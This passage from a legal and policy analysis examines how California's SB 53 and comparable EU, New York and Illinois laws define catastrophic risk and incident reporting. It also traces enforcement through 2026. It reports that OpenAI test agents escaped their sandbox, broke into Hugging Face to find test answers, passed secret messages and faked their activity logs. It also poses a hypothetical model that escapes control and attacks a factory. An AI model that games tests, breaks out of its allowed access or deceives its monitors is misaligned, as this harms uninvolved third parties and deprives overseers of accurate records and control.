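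Illinois, like New York, also penalises companies that operate without registering.

A European fine could be far larger than an American one. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer in California. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the total for a long-running breach is hard to predict.

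SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the statute sets no fine for those that don't. The Attorney General might still sue them under the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

The clause also provides only monetary remedies. The state must rely on another law if it wants a court to make a developer change its safety practices.

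### A cyberattack just below the thresholds

Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and attacks a factory's computers without anyone directing it. The attack causes an explosion that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $700 million of buildings and equipment. Shares in the factory's owner and its suppliers then lose $5 billion in value.

| Part of California's definition | Result |
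|---|---|
| A listed kind of conduct | Met: an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded control |
| A single incident | Met |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Not met: 40 people |
| More than $1 billion in damage to property | Not met: $700 million |
| Fall in share values | Excluded |

The harm falls short of a catastrophic risk, even though the total economic loss is $5.7 billion. The casualty and property thresholds are alternatives, so a prosecutor cannot combine 80% of one with 70% of the other. Eleven more serious injuries would have been enough, as would another $400 million in destroyed data or designs, because the law counts intangible property.

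The model may still have posed a catastrophic risk before the attack, because the definition concerns foreseeable risk. The developer should have considered how much more harm such an attack could do. If the explosion could easily have happened during a full shift and killed 200 people, the developer's framework should have covered that danger. The actual casualties matter more for incident reports.

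The developer would have to report this attack, which put 40 people in hospital, because a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident. If a criminal gang had directed the model throughout, there would probably have been no loss of control, because the model would have been obeying its user. The developer might then not have had to report the attack, even if it had caused the same injuries.

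The result differs under other definitions. Under SB 1047, the attack would have been a critical harm because the $700 million in damage exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold. In the EU, serious injury to one person is enough for a serious incident. New York's June 2025 bill required $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" and did not exclude shares, so lawyers could have argued over whether the $5 billion counted.

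### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The test was supposed to run in a closed environment, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

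California later sued over the intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it realised what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The agents' conduct fits two of the three kinds in California's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but the harm was far too small to meet the definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe limited financial harm and no physical injury, and conclude that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident therefore do not apply.

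| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm the law requires | Could it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody suffered an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, because the harm was too small |
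| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody suffered an injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The importance of injury is clearest in SB 53's loss-of-control clause. The complaint describes the episode as a loss of control and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The clause would not require OpenAI to report any of them unless someone was hurt.

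The deception clause applies only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents had met this condition, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The faked logs are fairly direct evidence of deception aimed at monitoring.

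The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it was trying to find out whether agents would deceive its staff. KQED took the law to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that.

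The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a court could reasonably decide either way on it. Arnold and Llerena considered the intrusion too remote from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The state could answer that hundreds of agents attacked an uninvolved company without supervision, and that the same conduct against a hospital or power company might do much more damage. But a break-in at one technology company does not show how likely damage on that scale would be.

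State officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings about two weeks later, so his answer does not reflect its evidence of false logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

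Another part of SB 53 may still have required OpenAI to report to the state. A large frontier developer must manage internal risks, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. If OpenAI reassessed that risk after the intrusion, it must include the result in the confidential summaries that it has to send the state regularly.

The duty to report would be no wider in New York or Illinois, whose laws use the same four kinds of incident. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. That is plausible, because the bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a failure of important controls, even if no one was injured. The state would still have had to show that the risk increased, which is also the weak point of a case under SB 53's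 deception clause.

### Vague wording

SB 53 does not define "material", "meaningful human oversight" or "deceptive techniques", although a developer that misreads them can face a penalty. It is also unclear when the 15-day reporting period begins if a company discovers an intrusion in July but does not learn until August that its agents falsified records.

Vague wording causes fewer problems in a disclosure law than in a ban. A developer unsure whether a risk is material can describe it in its framework and carry on, and the amount of any fine depends on how serious the violation was. This answers the objection to vague wording fairly well for the parts of the law on frameworks and public statements.

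The reply is less convincing for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena note that a developer or official often needs a full investigation to tell whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk. A report is supposed to start such an investigation, but under SB 53 someone must know the answer before they can decide whether a report is due. The report contains little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

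Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures. Loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. The state would receive many more reports, some of them trivial. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for less urgent events and accept a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the categories and to demand details that today's short reports leave out.

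OpenAI has also asked California to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This proposal describes the Hugging Face intrusion quite closely and does not use the word "catastrophic". However, the quoted text would not by itself require companies to tell the state what they found.

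The Chamber of Progress, which had also criticised SB 1047, wrote that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The objection is weaker since the July intrusion, in which a frontier model carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. It still applies to attacks on the scale in the definition, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

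### Causation

California's definition has two causal steps. The model must do something on the law's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and the developer's handling of the model must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. In the factory example, the explosion might also have depended on outdated software, a faulty valve and a manager who ignored an alarm. A developer could argue that the model's part was minor, or that human hackers would have done the same thing a month later.

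The outdated software and the faulty valve would not necessarily excuse the developer, because a material contribution need not be the only cause. The argument about human hackers has little support in the text, because the exclusion for publicly available information does not cover attacks.

Causation is easier to assess in a framework than in a lawsuit. Before an accident, a developer only has to consider whether its model could contribute significantly to one, and SB 53 does not make it compensate victims. If the developer misjudges its model's role, the likely result is a poor assessment.

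After an accident, it may be unclear whether the model caused the harm. Suppose a model that has escaped control shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. The developer must report a loss of control "causing" death within 15 days, but doctors could take months to decide whether the patient would have died anyway. The law lets developers amend a report later, so a cautious company has a reason to file early and correct the details afterwards.

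This dispute would have mattered much more under SB 1047, whose civil penalties generally depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that broke the rules could have avoided a large fine by showing that its model had not caused the harm.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Two companies could both comply even if one acts when a model gives a biology student some useful help and the other acts only when a model can guide someone through every stage of making a weapon.

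A company can also lower its standards. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. SB 53 and New York's law both allow a company to change its framework in this way if it publishes and justifies the change.

The best defence of this approach is that companies know more about their models than legislators do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in poor rules if they act too early but may expose people to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a way out, because companies' disclosures give policymakers evidence for later rules. The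 group that wrote the report, led by Scott Singer, included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the working group behind SB 53.

SB 53 gives government bodies little power to verify what companies claim, although the report also states that this approach empowers them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but the law does not let it inspect a company, demand its test data or commission an audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

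Ziosi and the other contributors accept that the law is incomplete. They want California to build up independent testing of models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself without human researchers. They also say the state must settle some practical questions early, including how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

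Officials could answer much of the objection to self-set thresholds by requiring every developer to specify what its model must be able to do before each safeguard applies. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but readers could compare them across companies. SB 53 gives no agency a general power to write such a rule, however, so the state would have to rely on guidance or pass another law.

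Since working on the report, Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, adviser Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services. These connections make the report unusually well informed about practice, but they are also a reason to check its favourable assessment of the law against the statute and the first year of enforcement.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By the start of December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 or fines under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk were publicly known. Officials had started investigations, and California had sued OpenAI under older laws.

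| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | The EU's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | AI Act |
| September | California opens a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion | State law generally |
| End of September | California subpoenas OpenAI | The same investigation |
| 12 November | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies | Unfair Competition Law |
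| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

The European requests for information are the only step in the table that officials took under a law built around a catastrophic-risk term. Some concerned safety and security, and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, but the Commission can fine a developer for failing to answer or for giving misleading information.

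In the United States, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced Pennsylvania's participation. An investigation by the California Attorney General followed. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, and into the wider industry's compliance with California law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

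By contrast, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

In the suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

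The state is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Bonta may have chosen the older laws because they allow court orders, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for.

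SB 53 could still matter to the dispute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If one of those policies was part of its published framework, breaking it could also violate SB 53. A misleading claim about safeguards could also violate the law if it concerned the management of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI disputes the state's case. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

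The groups behind the private suit seek a broader remedy, a halt to further development by five leading companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants.

The complaint uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and relies on the companies' own warnings, such as a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, however, private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult for advocacy groups whose main concern is a future disaster. If the suit succeeded, a court could stop companies from developing models without applying any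 statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Such an order would go further than SB 1047 would have.

The current New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither could be enforced in 2026. California's first yearly summaries of incidents and of whistleblowers' reports are also due from that date. If the incident summary is empty, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe, developers failed to report incidents, or the definition excluded what happened.

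## Why the terms lasted in some texts and were dropped from others

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after Biden signed it, while EU law still uses "systemic risk" and the laws of three American states use "catastrophic risk". Four explanations seem plausible. Statutes are harder to cancel than executive orders, legislators may have kept the strong wording by accepting weaker duties, leading AI companies supported some of the laws, and the 2026 incidents with AI agents may have made the language easier to defend.

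### The lack of a word count

No published study appears to have counted these terms in official documents year by year, which would be the most direct way to see which ones lasted.

The closest study is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). It examined 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rated each document as having no coverage, minimal coverage or "good coverage" of each of 24 kinds of risk. "Good coverage" typically means at least a paragraph with specific measures. The project that produced the ratings chose this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents.

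Hung and colleagues measured each risk's breadth, the share of 684 documents that mention it, and its depth, the share of those mentioning it that cover it well. They found that system security, robustness and governance received more attention than most socioeconomic and environmental risks, or the risks of several AI agents interacting. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it well.

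These scores record what each text is about, so a bill on biological weapons would get the same score whether its drafters wrote "catastrophic", "severe" or "serious". A failed bill counts as much as a statute.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores policies by how strongly they emphasise five goals, including safety, national security and industrial policy. This method could help measure a shift towards competitiveness, but it does not track particular terms.

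### The cases compared

No count is available, so the explanations have to be tested against individual cases. In the last column, "too early" means the decision came before the incidents of summer 2026.

| Case | Outcome | Legal form | Weaker duties | Company support | 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order | Dropped, January 2025 | Fits | No | No | Too early |
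| "Catastrophic" in the summit texts | Dropped, May 2024 | No | No | No | Too early |
| "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | Kept | Partly | No | Partly | Too early |
| "Critical harm" in SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never in force | No | Partly | Too early |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | Kept | Fits | Partly | Fits | Too early |
| "Critical harm" in New York | Replaced, March 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Too early |
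| "Catastrophic risk" in Illinois | Adopted, July 2026 | Fits | No | Fits | Too early |
| Weapons and hacking in the White House accord | Returned, September 2026 | No | Partly | Fits | Fits |

### Legal form

The type of legal text explains the federal cases well. Biden's definition was in an executive order and lasted only until Trump signed another, while the definitions of catastrophic and existential risk that Congress enacted in 2022 were still in the U.S. Code in 2025. SB 53, also a statute, survived Trump's later order against state AI laws.

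However, a term in a statute lasts only until enough legislators want to change it. Governor Hochul signed "critical harm" into New York law in December 2025, and an amendment replaced it three months later. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months but left the duties for systemic-risk models unchanged. Both sets of rules were in the same regulation, so their legal form cannot explain the difference.

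Whether a text was repealed does not explain why drafters reuse some of its terms and abandon others. Nobody repealed the Bletchley Declaration, yet ministers left "catastrophic" out of the next summit's texts. Biden's order was revoked, but three state laws still use its threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Strong words and weaker duties

In California and New York, the duties became weaker while the wording became, if anything, stronger. The earlier texts used "critical harm" and banned some releases, while the later ones used "catastrophic risk" and mainly required disclosure. New York's June 2025 bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The amended law cut both maximums to a tenth of those amounts. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for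 Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

This does not appear to have been an exchange, because the opponents whose letter is included in the committee's analysis of SB 53 did not ask for a milder term. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They objected to the revenue threshold because it excluded "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models. They also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

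The letter does criticise the whistleblower clause on danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" as too subjective, but the groups wanted a clearer line between what employees could and could not report.

The timing doesn't fit an exchange very well either. "Catastrophic risk" was in SB 53 by July 2025, when legislators were adding duties to the bill, and the main cuts came in September. It seems more likely that supporters gave up little to keep the term because opponents concentrated on scope, duties and fines.

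Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its drafters' concessions to critics. In February 2024, *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticized the bill's unclear performance test, its certification of models before training, and its proposed Frontier Model Division. The drafters had removed all three by the end of August, before the veto.

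Other cases show that strong terms can accompany substantial duties. Illinois adopted the term "catastrophic risk" along with yearly audits, and the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risk. The Paris and New Delhi statements did not mention catastrophe, even though they placed no duties on anyone.

### Company support

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after amendments narrowed it. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did. It also argued that, without a law, companies might cut back safety work to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office also presented the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic still warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and wanted developers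 to give more detail about their tests.

OpenAI's position changed more. It had opposed SB 1047, but in April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that used similar numbers for the opposite purpose. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill would have shielded developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer needed a public safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

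Under that bill, a developer could have escaped ordinary lawsuits if its model injured 100 people, but not if it injured 99. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill and supported SB 3261, which used "catastrophic risk" for incident reporting. The companies therefore disagreed less about how large a catastrophe was than about its legal consequences.

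A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The company said in a Daily Herald article that it had worked with Illinois policymakers "as the bill took shape". It then published a blueprint on 2 June that would codify measures from the California, New York and Illinois texts in federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this approach "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026). He urges states to pass laws that "mirror one another", with safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He also warns against "policy creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A company that operates nationally has an interest in a single definition. But OpenAI went further than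 SB 53 by supporting audits, which Wiener had dropped from the bill.

It is hard to tell how much these endorsements mattered. Three trade groups opposed the Illinois audits, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods, according to the NYU Stern Center. The bill still passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, as Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic may have reassured hesitant legislators, or they may have endorsed a bill that would have passed anyway. In 2024, Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 did not prevent the veto.

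### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, around the time Illinois legislators passed SB 315. Mondaq describes the framework as designed to match the laws of all three states, but the framework itself names only SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Because the three states share a definition, OpenAI may not have to change much to comply with the other two laws.

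OpenAI's document shows how a statutory term can enter a company's procedures. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk, and slightly adapts California's figures. SB 53's threshold includes both deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI refers to more than 50 "fatalities". The narrower wording may not matter, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not a complete definition.

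The four risk categories come from the EU's Code. For loss of control, OpenAI combines California's list of crimes that a model might commit alone with the Code's test of whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

OpenAI divides three of the categories into capability tiers. In the middle tier for chemical and biological weapons, a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In the top tier, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or make a biological agent without human intervention. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

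In the framework, OpenAI also promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. California could penalise OpenAI for breaking this promise, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. OpenAI also keeps a separate safety policy, its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The 2026 incidents

The incidents cannot explain the state laws, which came first. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion later that month, and the California and New York texts are older. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

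Advances in the models are a more likely explanation for the terms in the earlier texts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says recent developments in capabilities were renewing attention to risk even as the federal government opposed state regulation. It also reports signs of a consensus on safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The incidents fit the texts of autumn 2026 much better. The White House accord includes a promise to prevent unintended hacking, and the British government announced plans on "loss-of-control" risks. But these texts mainly brought back language about hacking and human control, not the word "catastrophic". The FRONTIER Act, introduced after the intrusion, does use that word, but its sponsors had already included it in their June draft.

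### Present harms and catastrophic harms

Critics argue that this vocabulary draws attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination. Two official decisions support them. The EU's Code moved discrimination off its main list of systemic risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute said it would not focus on bias. The Omnibus delay to the rules on high-risk uses also fits their argument, although legislators gave practical reasons for it.

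There is less evidence that the public debate moved the same way. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified articles about AI in Sweden by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term risks, and most articles made no central argument about risk. The study covers debate in one country, so it cannot show what legislators neglected. Hung and colleagues found little coverage of most socioeconomic risks in federal documents. This is consistent with the critics' complaint, but it does not show that catastrophic risks displaced socioeconomic ones.

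A legislature can also address both catastrophic risk and present harms. SB 3261 would have combined reports on catastrophic risk with liability for harm to children. SB 53's supporters included trade unions and children's groups as well as AI safety organisations, so many people who work on present harms evidently did not see the bill as competing with their work.

Catastrophic-risk laws may be easier to pass. The law firm Akerman contrasts SB 315 with Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, which Akerman describes as an attempt to prescribe what developers' models should say or do. Hardly anyone defends a model that helps make nerve agents, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination and who should prevent it.

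### Speculation and narrow definitions

ITIF objected to certification before training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. It quoted *Frontier AI Regulation* in support, although that paper had used the same uncertainty to argue for acting early.

Much of ITIF's objection does not apply to SB 53, because the law requires disclosure instead of certification. Akerman loosely compares this kind of law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose information and the public judges it. But investors can decline to buy a company's shares, while the victims of an epidemic would not have chosen to use the model that helped cause it. Requiring disclosure makes it less costly for companies to act on an uncertain danger, but it may protect the public poorly if the danger is real.

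Critics also say that definitions this narrow may never apply. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this criticism, since California officials decided it did not have to be reported. But a definition can affect developers before anyone is hurt. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's tiers also apply to models that have never harmed anyone. The criticism is strongest for serious dangers that fall below SB 53's thresholds, because developers can leave them out of their frameworks.
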